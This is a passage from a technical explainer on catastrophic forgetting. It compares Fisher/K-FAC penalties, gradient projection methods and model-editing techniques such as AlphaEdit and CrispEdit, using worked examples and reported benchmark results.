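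$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k\,a_j a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l].$$

It then needs to store only two small matrices, $S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ and $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$. The layer's full curvature matrix is approximately their Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, which replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times $S$. If $V$ is the change in the layer's weights, the quadratic form in the penalty is $\operatorname{tr}(V^\top S V A)$, which a program can compute without building the full matrix.

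For a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the storage is:

| Form | Numbers stored | With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | $d_{\text{in}}^2\,d_{\text{out}}^2$ | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| K-FAC | $d_{\text{in}}^2 + d_{\text{out}}^2$ | 2,000,000 |
| Diagonal | $d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}$ | 1,000,000 |

K-FAC reproduces the diagonal valley exactly if $a$ and $b$ are weights into the same unit and their inputs are always equal and opposite, but it ignores interactions between layers. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports estimating the factors for eight image tasks in four minutes, using 128 examples per task.

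Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the extra detail helps. On 50 tasks of Permuted MNIST, a small network with a K-FAC penalty averaged over 90% accuracy, close to joint training and well above the diagonal version. They also trained a network on five image datasets in the order shown here, with separate outputs for each:

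| Dataset | EWC (diagonal) | EWC with K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| notMNIST (letters) | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| SVHN (street numbers) | 79.8% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Average | 83.0% | 85.3% |

Nearly all of the gain is on the last two datasets. The diagonal penalty preserved performance on the early tasks about as well but left less freedom to learn the later ones, as would be expected if it penalises movement too strongly in directions that don't harm the early tasks.

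### Results for language models

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* that EWC triples the memory needed for a large model, because it requires a frozen copy of the old parameters and an equally large set of Fisher values.

In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) nevertheless applied EWC to all 2 billion parameters of a Google model. They trained it further on Lithuanian web text and estimated the Fisher information from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. Without a penalty, the model became significantly less accurate and got worse at mathematics. EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English benchmarks and improved results on five of the seven Lithuanian ones. The experiment did not include a uniform penalty, so it cannot show how much the Fisher weights contributed.

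Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin trainable matrices, so the penalty has to cover only a small number of parameters. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics and used three sets of commonsense questions to represent its old abilities:

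| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Diagonal Fisher | $10^3$ | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Diagonal Fisher | $10^5$ | 65.7% | 24.9% |
| Uniform | $5\times10^{-4}$ | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Uniform | $10^{-1}$ | 65.7% | 18.4% |

At the same commonsense score of 65.7%, the model scored 6.5 points higher in mathematics with the Fisher penalty than with the uniform one. The exact margin is uncertain because the mathematics scores varied by up to 3.6 points between runs and $10^3$ had done better than $10^5$ on validation data. One small batch from each commonsense dataset was enough to estimate the curvature. Even when the estimate used a batch from only one dataset, the penalty reduced forgetting on all three.

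K-FAC brought no further gain here. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that, once the two thin matrices are multiplied together, their K-FAC penalty treats all the low-rank terms alike and loses much of its extra detail. Another drawback of measuring the two matrices separately is that the effect of changing one depends on the current values of the other. Zheng and colleagues instead measure the Fisher information for the product of the two. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, an image model's final accuracy was 87.9% with this method, 86.4% with separate measurements and 83.0% without a penalty.

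Other comparisons of K-FAC with the diagonal have had mixed results. *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (On and Beigi, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment with the language model BERT in which K-FAC cut forgetting by 51% and the diagonal by 27%. When On and Beigi adapted the speech recogniser Whisper to recordings of company earnings calls, they found no significant difference between the two.

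That experiment also shows that a penalty can be unnecessary. The error rate on a separate set of earnings calls fell by 4.9 points without a penalty, 4.0 with the K-FAC penalty and 3.7 with the diagonal one. Both sets of calls came from the same collection, so learning one helped with the other, and the penalties only reduced that benefit.

### Away from the centre of the bowl

Like the second-order formula, the bowl is accurate only near $w_1$, even with the full Hessian. The loss of the two-weight network, $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, has a curved valley along $ab = 1$, but the bowl at (1, 1) has a straight one. A penalty can therefore allow a harmful move, such as one to (2, 0), where the bowl predicts no forgetting but the true loss is 0.5. It can also discourage a harmless move, such as one to (2, 0.5), where the bowl predicts a loss of 0.125 but the true loss is zero.

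Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar error in a network trained on one Atari game. They added random noise only to weights with no Fisher information, which should have had no effect on the score. This noise lowered the score as much as noise added to all the weights in inverse proportion to their Fisher information. The missing off-diagonal entries cannot explain this, because a zero on the diagonal of a Fisher matrix means the rest of its row is also zero. A more likely explanation is that the noise was too large for a local estimate to be accurate. For example, if a ReLU unit never activates on the old data, its incoming weights have no Fisher information, but a large change to those weights can switch the unit on.

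### Errors over many tasks

The original EWC adds a separate quadratic penalty for every old task, centred on the weights reached after training on that task. Ferenc Huszár objected in 2018 that this counts early tasks more than once. Suppose three tasks have losses $\tfrac12 w^2$, $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w-4)^2$. After the first task $w$ is 0, and after the second, with the penalty for the first, it is 1. The penalties are now centred on 0 and 1. The first task counts through its own penalty and again through the second, because it pulled the second penalty's centre from 2 to 1. After the third task $w$ is 1.67, whereas minimising the sum of the three losses gives 2.

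Ritter and colleagues avoid this by merging the old tasks into a single bowl, as Nair and colleagues do. After each task they move its centre to the latest solution and add the new curvature to the total:

$$\Lambda_t = \Lambda_{t-1} + H_t(w_t).$$

In the example, this gives exactly 2. But in a real network, the total includes curvature measured at solutions that the parameters have since left. Ritter and colleagues checked how much this matters by using the old data to recalculate every task's curvature at the latest solution. The recalculation made no significant difference on 50 tasks of Permuted MNIST, though the result might differ for tasks that move the parameters further.

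A Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding one to the penalty never reduces the penalty's curvature in any direction. The weights therefore have less and less room to move with each later task.

### Choosing the penalty strength

On Permuted MNIST, Ritter and colleagues found that performance on the first task declined with $\lambda = 1$, the value implied by the derivation. With K-FAC and $\lambda = 3$, the network did about equally well on the first and latest tasks. With $\lambda = 100$, it retained the first task perfectly but could not learn new ones well. The diagonal penalty did not achieve a comparable balance at any value they tried.

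A similar trade-off appears in language models. When *GAIN* (2026) applied EWC with LoRA to GPT-2 Large, forgetting was 3.3% at $\lambda = 10^3$, −5.3% at $10^4$ and −11.7% at $10^5$, where negative values mean that performance on the old domains improved. But the model adapted less to new domains as $\lambda$ increased.

A value of $\lambda$ that works well in one experiment is a poor guide to what will work in another. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) uses 0.5, while Šliogeris and colleagues tried values up to $10^{12}$, at which their model hardly changed. Part of the difference may come from how researchers calculate the Fisher information, since van de Ven found that this alone can shift the best $\lambda$ by orders of magnitude.

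High values of $\lambda$ also make training unstable. With $\lambda = 3$, the sharp direction of the first valley has a curvature of 300, so gradient descent diverges at learning rates above about 0.0067. Ritter and colleagues had to lower the learning rate as they raised the penalty.

Choosing $\lambda$ well also requires measuring forgetting, which takes some old data or a substitute for it. Ikram and colleagues prefer a hard limit on the predicted damage partly because $\lambda$ is hard to tune.

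## Projecting updates into low-curvature directions

With a penalty, training can still move the parameters in the old task's sharp directions if the new task gains enough from it. A projection rules those directions out. Before each step, the algorithm removes the part of the new task's gradient $g$ that would change the old tasks' results, and follows what is left. If the columns of $M$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the protected directions, the projected gradient is

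$$\tilde g = g - MM^\top g.$$

In the two-valley example, the old task's loss is sharply curved along $u$ and flat along $v$. Blocking updates along $u$ leaves only $v$ free, so training on the new task moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0, 5), where they stay. This prevents the slow drift towards (3, 5), which caused almost all the forgetting.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues protect the scores that a classifier gives to old examples. After training on the old task, their algorithm samples examples from it and computes, for each one, the gradient of the correct class's score. Moving the weights perpendicular to this gradient leaves the score unchanged to first order. The algorithm subtracts from each gradient its overlap with those already stored, then stores the result. During later training,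 it keeps every step perpendicular to all the stored gradients.

The gradient of the loss would be less useful here. It equals the score gradients multiplied by the prediction errors, so it is close to zero on examples the network has learned well.

Unless the projection removes the entire gradient, a small enough projected step still lowers the new task's loss, because the gradient $g$ and its projection $\tilde g$ satisfy $g^\top\tilde g = \|\tilde g\|^2$.

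Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five tasks of Permuted MNIST and then tested it on all of them:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 60.6% | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 93.0% | 80.6% |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 79.5% | 92.4% | 88.4% |
| A-GEM (stores old examples) | 85.5% | 93.9% | 89.4% |
| Joint training | 93.2% | 88.4% | 91.1% |

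Orthogonal gradient descent's large lead over EWC did not hold up in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021), which ran both methods on ten such tasks. The hidden layers were the same size as in the earlier comparison, and the number of passes through the data was the same. EWC averaged 90.0% accuracy and orthogonal gradient descent 82.6%. The number of tasks differed, but a reversal this large suggests that tuning the baselines matters as much as choosing between a penalty and a projection.

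Storage is the method's most obvious weakness. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task, each with about 90,000 entries, for a total of 18 million numbers. This is over 100 times the number of pixels in 200 MNIST images, so the method makes sense mainly when the images themselves cannot be stored. Computation grows too, because each update has to compare the new gradient with every stored one (*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, 2026).

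The protection also holds only near the old solution, because the stored gradients were computed there. Farajtabar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and found that high rates made forgetting worse. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that the method is robust to forgetting in networks so wide that their score gradients hardly change during training. In ordinary networks the gradients do change, which Bennani and colleagues identify as an important limit in practice.

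### Protecting the inputs of each layer

A layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Suppose training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, and that $\Delta W x = 0$ for every input $x$ that the layer receives from old examples. Then

$$(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx,$$

so the layer's output on old examples stays the same. The next layer therefore receives the same inputs as before. If its own change satisfies the same condition, its output stays the same too, and so on up to the final answer. The step size does not matter, because a layer's output is linear in its weights. This is a stronger guarantee than that of orthogonal gradient descent, which holds only for small movements.

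The condition is easy to enforce during training. For one training example, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal from the layer above, so each row of the gradient is a multiple of the layer's input $x$. For instance, suppose a single unit has two weights, an old input of (3, 4) and a new gradient of (2, 1). The part of the gradient along (3, 4) is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), and a step in that direction does not change the old output, since 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.

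Real inputs usually have at least a little variation in every direction, which would leave nothing free. Gradient Projection Memory, the method of Saha and colleagues, therefore protects only the directions in which old inputs vary most. After each task, it passes a sample of examples through the network and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $R$. A singular value decomposition then finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the matrix. The method keeps the smallest number $k$ for which

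$$\|R_k\|_F^2 \ge \epsilon\,\|R\|_F^2,$$

where $R_k$ is the best approximation to $R$ with $k$ directions. On Permuted MNIST, the threshold $\epsilon$ was 0.95 for the first layer and 0.99 for the others. For later tasks, the method first subtracts what the stored directions already cover, so tasks with similar inputs add few new ones. In a convolutional layer, small patches of the image play the part of the inputs.

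For a layer with $d$ inputs, the memory can never exceed $d^2$ numbers, however many examples or tasks there are. On Permuted MNIST it was about 400 times smaller than the memory for orthogonal gradient descent. The accuracy was also good:

| Benchmark | EWC | Replay | Gradient Projection Memory | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 90.0% | 87.2% | 93.9% | 96.7% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 68.8% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 79.6% |
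| Split miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 52.0% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 69.5% |
| Five different image datasets | 88.6% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% |

On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet (a set of photographs in 100 classes), accuracy on old tasks did not fall on average. The remaining gap of seven to nine points with joint training must therefore come from learning each task less well in the first place. All these tests except Permuted MNIST gave the network the task label. In an experiment without task labels, where the network had to choose among the classes of all tasks, a method with replay did better. Saha and colleagues think some replay is inevitable in that setting.

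Adam-NSCL, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, protects inputs in much the same way. It sums $xx^\top$ over each layer's old inputs and keeps updates in the approximate null space of the resulting matrix. It also projects the finished update of Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, instead of the raw gradient. The order matters because Adam's rescaling can undo a projection applied before it. In the example above, Adam would turn the projected gradient (0.8, −0.6) into a first step proportional to (1, −1), which changes the old output again.

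### Paths along which the outputs stay constant

Both approaches store a set of directions once and then move in straight lines within the remaining directions. In 2022, Guruprasad Raghavan, Matt Thomson and colleagues proposed following curves instead, which they call functionally invariant paths. At each point, the algorithm measures how much moving in each direction would change the network's outputs on old inputs. It takes a small step that makes progress on the new goal while changing those outputs as little as possible, then measures again.

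In the two-weight network with output $ab$, an algorithm that keeps using the gradient stored at (1, 1) can move in a straight line to (2, 0), where the output is 0. Recomputing the gradient after every step makes the path follow the curve $ab=1$, where the output stays at 1.

The algorithm measures a step $\Delta$ by the squared change it causes in the outputs, averaged over the old inputs. This is approximately the average of $\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For the squared loss, the average of $J^\top J$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the path avoids the same sharp directions as a penalty would, but the algorithm keeps updating its estimate of those directions. It therefore needs old inputs throughout training, though not their labels, which makes it closer to replay than to the methods that keep only a list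 of directions.

### AlphaEdit

Projection has a practical use in model editing, which changes particular facts in a language model without retraining it. Here the edits serve as the new task and everything else the model can do as the old one.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) builds on the view that some layers work like a lookup table. A layer receives a vector for the subject of a sentence, called a key, and its weight matrix $W$ turns this into a value that contains the associated fact. Let $K_0$ hold the keys of facts to preserve, $K_1$ and $V_1$ the keys and desired values of the new facts, and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. The method computes a matrix $P$ that projects onto the directions perpendicular to all the keys in $K_0$, then solves

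$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \big\|(W+\tilde\Delta P)K_1-V_1\big\|_F^2+\big\|\tilde\Delta P K_p\big\|_F^2+\lambda\big\|\tilde\Delta P\big\|_F^2.$$

The weight change $\tilde\Delta P$ has no effect on the preserved keys, because $PK_0=0$. The first term of the objective inserts the new facts, and the last keeps the change small. Only the middle term protects earlier edits, and it is a penalty rather than a hard constraint.

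*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments with 2,000 edits to each of three models. As in the original paper, at least 99% of the edits on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, made the model prefer the new answer to the old one. But the models also got worse on facts about related subjects that should have stayed the same. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters fell from 89.5% to 69.0% on these facts, close to the 67.9% in the original paper. The guarantee covers only the keys in $K_0$, which evidently leave out some of the knowledge worth preserving.

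Performance on general language tasks was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Results on newer model families were uneven, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to the method's assumptions about how a model's layers are built. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' refusals of unsafe requests.

### How CrispEdit works

CrispEdit, introduced by Ikram and colleagues in February 2026, protects the old loss instead of the layer's inputs. It starts from a constrained problem:

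$$\min_{w}\ L_{\text{edit}}(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(L_{\text{cap}}(w),\,L_{\text{cap}}(w_0)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

$L_{\text{edit}}$ is the loss on the edits, $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the loss on a reference set that represents the model's existing capabilities, and $w_0$ is the original parameter vector. The function $d$ measures how far the model has moved, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

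The plain difference in loss would have a slope term unless the model were at a minimum, so Ikram and colleagues use the Bregman divergence for $d$. For an example with label $y$, let $f_0$ be the original model's output and $f$ the edited model's. The divergence is

$$\ell(f,y)-\ell(f_0,y)-\nabla\ell(f_0,y)^\top(f-f_0).$$

The last term removes the slope, so the second-order approximation is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\Delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix.

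For the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(f-f_0)^2$, which does not depend on the label $y$. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' predicted probabilities, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The constraint therefore preserves what the model predicts, including its mistakes. If the right answer is 3 and the output improves from 2 to 2.5, the squared loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, but the divergence rises from 0 to 0.125.

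The next step is to find the directions to remove. Let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of $G$. CrispEdit blocks the smallest number $k$ of leading eigenvectors for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_k}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_n}\ge\gamma,$$

and projects every gradient onto the rest. The energy threshold $\gamma$ takes over the role of $\varepsilon$, but it doesn't do quite the same job. It limits the curvature of the allowed directions and not the distance the parameters travel, so the algorithm never checks whether the original constraint holds.

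A full projection matrix would be as large as $G$ itself, so CrispEdit works with each layer's two small K-FAC matrices, $A$ for the inputs and $S$ for the output side. Let $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{out}}$ contain their eigenvectors, and let $Q$ be the layer's gradient. CrispEdit then computes

$$Q^{\text{proj}}=U_{\text{out}}\Big(\big(U_{\text{out}}^\top\,Q\,U_{\text{in}}\big)\odot M\Big)U_{\text{in}}^\top.$$

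The innermost matrix product rotates the gradient so that each entry corresponds to one pair of eigenvectors. The curvature for that pair is the product of their eigenvalues. The mask $M$ is 0 where this curvature is above the cutoff and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The outer matrices then rotate the result back. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this requires storing about 3 million numbers.

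Suppose the eigenvalues are 3 and 0.5 on the input side, and 4 and 0.1 on the output side. The four products are:

| | Input eigenvalue 3 | Input eigenvalue 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Output eigenvalue 4** | 12 | 2 |
| **Output eigenvalue 0.1** | 0.3 | 0.05 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the mask removes the 12 and the 2, which make up 98% of the total. It keeps the 0.3, although that entry belongs to the old task's strongest input direction.

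### Protecting inputs is stricter than protecting the loss

A method that protects inputs would have blocked the whole first column of that table. It does not account for what the rest of the network does with a layer's output. Suppose two units receive the same input and the network adds their outputs. Raising one output by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the layer's output but not the network's final output. Loss protection therefore permits this change, which input protection would block.

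Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every direction that input protection allows is in the null space of $G$. If $\Delta W x=0$ for all old inputs, the network's outputs do not change, so the quadratic form in $G$ is zero. The reverse is false, and the difference can be large. If the old inputs to the same million-weight layer span 900 directions but the old loss depends on only 100 directions of the layer's output, input protection leaves 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 dimensions free. With K-FAC, only 900 × 100 = 90,000 dimensions need protection, which leaves 910,000 free.

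The extra freedom weakens the guarantee, because a direction in the null space of $G$ is safe only near the original parameters, whereas a change that has no effect on old inputs is safe at any size.

In a small test, Ikram and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST, and compared projections over a range of thresholds. Projecting with the full Hessian gave the best trade-off between the two tasks. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close, K-FAC did reasonably well, and protecting the inputs, as Adam-NSCL does, was clearly worse.

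### How well CrispEdit works

The main experiments applied 3,000 edits at a time to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Ikram and colleagues estimated the curvature of five layers from Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned those layers on the edits with projected gradients. They measured reliability by having the model answer the edited questions freely and asking another language model to grade the answers. They put the questions both with a short instruction to answer, called the context, and without it. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. These are the results for edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset:

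| Method | Reliability, with context | Reliability, no context | IFEval | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.3 | 73.5 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 5 min |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 29.6 | 39.5 | 29 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 4 min |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 71.1 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 74.0 | 44 min |

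More edits succeeded with CrispEdit than with AlphaEdit. CrispEdit also preserved the model's mathematical ability, while AlphaEdit lowered its GSM8K score by 28 points. CrispEdit's apparent gain from 73.5 to 76.0 could be noise, because each capability test used only 200 questions, which gives a score near 75% a standard error of about 3 points.

Adam-NSCL did more damage than fine-tuning with no projection, although in theory it is stricter than CrispEdit. It learned the edits, with a reliability of 98.8 when the test supplied the correct preceding words, but in free generation it tended to repeat part of the answer endlessly. Ikram and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's weak results to the strictness of input protection. They argue that to learn the edits, the method has to lower its threshold so far that it no longer protects the old inputs well. The same may be true of Adam-NSCL.

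CrispEdit's lead in reliability is less secure than its lead in preservation. It used $\gamma=0.7$ for ZsRE and 0.9 for the other two datasets, values at or near the best for reliability on the same data. With 0.9 on ZsRE, its reliability would have been 71.2, about the same as AlphaEdit's. CrispEdit also received all the edits together, while AlphaEdit received them in batches. The sequential version of CrispEdit, which processes 100 edits at a time and merges their curvature into the running estimate, is a fairer comparison and shows no clear advantage with context.

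On the other datasets, AlphaEdit sometimes edited more successfully. On WikiBigEdit, a collection of facts from Wikidata, reliability without context was 73.9 for AlphaEdit, 28.4 for CrispEdit and 40.8 for CrispEdit's sequential version. On CounterFact, the figures were 50.5, 38.4 and 39.1. But AlphaEdit's GSM8K scores dropped to 58.0 and 37.5, while both versions of CrispEdit stayed at 73 or above.

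The reference set can be surprisingly small. With $\gamma=0.9$ on ZsRE, varying the number of Wikipedia samples had these effects:

| Samples | Reliability, with context | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no projection) | 46.8 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 57.5 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

One hundred samples from an encyclopedia were enough, and they preserved even mathematical skill. This suggests that quite different abilities share many sharp directions, at least in these five layers. Edits also failed more often without a projection, partly because a damaged model has trouble producing a fluent answer.

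After 10,000 ZsRE edits, CrispEdit's reliability was 77.4 with context and its GSM8K score was 71.0. AlphaEdit's scores fell to 0.3 and 0.0, which is consistent with the decline Suresh and Hariharan found after 5,000 edits. But CrispEdit's reliability without context also fell, from 57.4 to 31.1.

CrispEdit preserved existing abilities less well in a smaller model. After 3,000 edits to Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it kept the GSM8K score at 58.5, but IFEval fell from 48.3 to 32.8 and a science test from 52.0 to 42.0. One possible cause is the Adam optimiser. Ikram and colleagues describe projecting the gradient before the update, but Adam then rescales it, which can move the step out of the allowed subspace. They do not test this explanation.

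### Low-rank adapters

An algorithm can build the restriction into the trainable parameters instead of projecting every gradient. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) writes each layer's update as the product of two thin matrices, as LoRA does. One matrix is frozen and spans the input directions in which old examples vary least. Training changes only the other matrix, so every update stays inside the chosen subspace.

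This still requires old inputs. The method in *PLATE* tries to do without them by inferring the directions from the weights. Each layer's update has the form

$$\Delta W = BAQ^\top,$$

and only the small matrix $A$ is trainable. $B$ selects output units whose weights closely resemble those of other units. $Q$ spans the input directions to which the layer's remaining weights respond least. The reasoning is that training aligns a layer's weights with the main directions of its inputs, so directions that the weights ignore were probably unimportant in the training data.

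The theory behind the method bounds the restricted curvature $\lambda(S)$, the highest directional curvature within the allowed subspace $S$, by a simpler quantity. Let $\varepsilon(S)$ be the largest change in the model's outputs on old data, to first order, that a displacement of length 1 within $S$ can cause. Near a well-trained solution, $\lambda(S)\le\beta\,\varepsilon(S)^2$, where $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss curves as the outputs change (½ for cross-entropy with several classes). The worst forgetting over displacements up to length $\rho$ is then at most

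$$F_{\max}\le\tfrac12\,\beta\,\varepsilon(S)^2\rho^2$$

plus terms of order $\rho^3$. If $\varepsilon(S)$ is 0.1 and the displacement has length 2, for example, cross-entropy rises by at most about 0.01. The paper also proves a matching lower bound under an additional assumption about curvature. Unless $\varepsilon(S)$ is exactly zero, some direction in $S$ causes forgetting proportional to $\varepsilon(S)^2\rho^2$. Training need not move in that direction, but an approximate projection can't rule it out.

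In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on examples of mathematical reasoning. Its scores on mathematics tests rose by about 13 points with both LoRA and PLATE, but its IFEval score fell by about 16 points with LoRA and almost none with PLATE. In a smaller test, a network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. Its accuracy on the first five digits fell by 26 points with full fine-tuning, 7 to 9 with LoRA and about 2 with PLATE.

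Further experiments partly support the explanation. Replacing $Q$ with random directions raised forgetting on the digits from 0.2% to between 1.5 and 2.4%, while choosing the output units at random did not affect it. The protection therefore comes from the input side. On real inputs, the weights' main directions captured far more variation than random ones in most parts of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but hardly more in the value matrices of its attention layers. When few parameters were trainable, LoRA also learned the new task better.

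### Does the angle between tasks govern forgetting?

If projection works by keeping tasks perpendicular, the angle between their gradients should predict how much a model forgets. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a formula for it:

$$F=\alpha\,(1-\cos^2\theta)+\beta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the smallest principal angle between the subspaces that two tasks' gradients span, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to data. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one above.) The fitted $\alpha$ is 1.93, so forgetting is lowest when the subspaces share a direction and highest when they are perpendicular, which is the opposite of the assumption behind projection methods.

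The derivation does not establish the formula. It bounds forgetting by a term proportional to $\cos\theta$ plus a constant, then replaces the cosine with $1-\cos^2\theta$. But this replacement is zero at $\theta = 0$, where the cosine is largest. Steele acknowledges that the sign of the relationship comes from the fit, not the theory.

The experiments do not establish it either. The correlation of 0.994 comes from synthetic tasks that Steele built from gradient matrices with chosen angles. Across pairs of real CIFAR-100 tasks, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, so forgetting fell as the angle grew. Steele's explanation is that transfer is easier between similar tasks, which makes them harder to forget, but that would make forgetting rise with the angle. A separate analysis by layer found the predicted sign in six of seven layers. With only 8 to 10 pairs of tasks, none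 of these correlations is reliable. Steele estimates that a correlation of 0.5 in such a sample could reflect a true value anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9.

Steele also compared LoRA with O-LoRA, a version that encourages the updates for different tasks to be perpendicular. Forgetting was 13.5% with LoRA and 12.9% with O-LoRA, not a significant difference. But the average angle between updates was about 60 degrees with both methods, so the comparison doesn't test whether a wider angle would reduce forgetting. *PLATE* reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning Middle English forgot 10 to 100 times as much modern English with O-LoRA as with LoRA.

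### Running out of free directions

Each new task adds protected directions, and none ever becomes free again. Saha and colleagues report how much of the available space their method had filled by the end of each sequence:

| Sequence | Share of the space in use |
|---|---|
| 10 tasks of Split CIFAR-100 | 55% |
| 10 tasks of Permuted MNIST | 69% |
| 20 tasks of Split miniImageNet | 76% |
| 5 different image datasets | 78% |

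Twenty similar tasks took up about as much space as five dissimilar ones. If datasets continued to use space at the rate shown in the last row, a seventh would fill what remained, and the network could not learn anything more without breaking the constraint.

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold, which protects fewer directions but allows more forgetting. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) shrinks the gradient along each protected direction according to that direction's importance, instead of removing that component. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) looks for a low-rank approximation to the null space shared by the earlier and current tasks, and also varies the strength of the constraint. Protecting the loss instead of the inputs, as CrispEdit does, leaves more directions free for new updates from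 the start.

The threshold is hard to choose with any method, because the eigenvalues of trained networks tend to decline gradually. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) sorts the singular values of the old inputs and sets the threshold where the curve bends most sharply.

### Drift and lost transfer

Protected directions also become outdated, even when they are chosen to protect old inputs. If this protection were exact, the inputs to each layer would not change and the directions would not need to be measured again. But the threshold leaves a small part of every old input unprotected, so training slightly changes the first layer's output. The second layer then receives inputs that its stored directions do not fully cover, and the errors can grow from layer to layer. When PLATE learned four pairs of digits in sequence, accuracy on the first pair fell from 97.3%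 to 90.9%. The paper recommends the method only for short sequences of tasks.

The remedy is to measure the directions again. The method in *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning* (2021) passes stored old examples through the current network and replaces the old directions with new ones. In their small experiment, Ikram and colleagues recalculated the projection whenever the parameters had changed by more than 25%. Both approaches need some old data, so they lose one of the main attractions of projection.

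Projection causes a different problem when tasks are similar, because the new task often needs the directions that helped with the old one. In the two-task linear example, when the inputs are 10 degrees apart, the projection removes 97% of the gradient's squared length, so training at the same learning rate takes about 33 times as many steps.

Saha and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of 20 tasks, each with five related classes from CIFAR-100. Their projection method reached an average accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 61.0% for 20 separate networks. The projected network barely forgot, but earlier tasks restricted its learning more than they helped it. Old tasks cannot benefit from new ones either, because holding their outputs fixed also preserves their errors.

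Scaling the gradient along protected directions helps here too, because it allows some movement where tasks overlap. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* uses a simpler version that adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the projection, which lets a fixed fraction of the blocked gradient through. That fraction must be tuned, like the penalty strength that projection was meant to replace.

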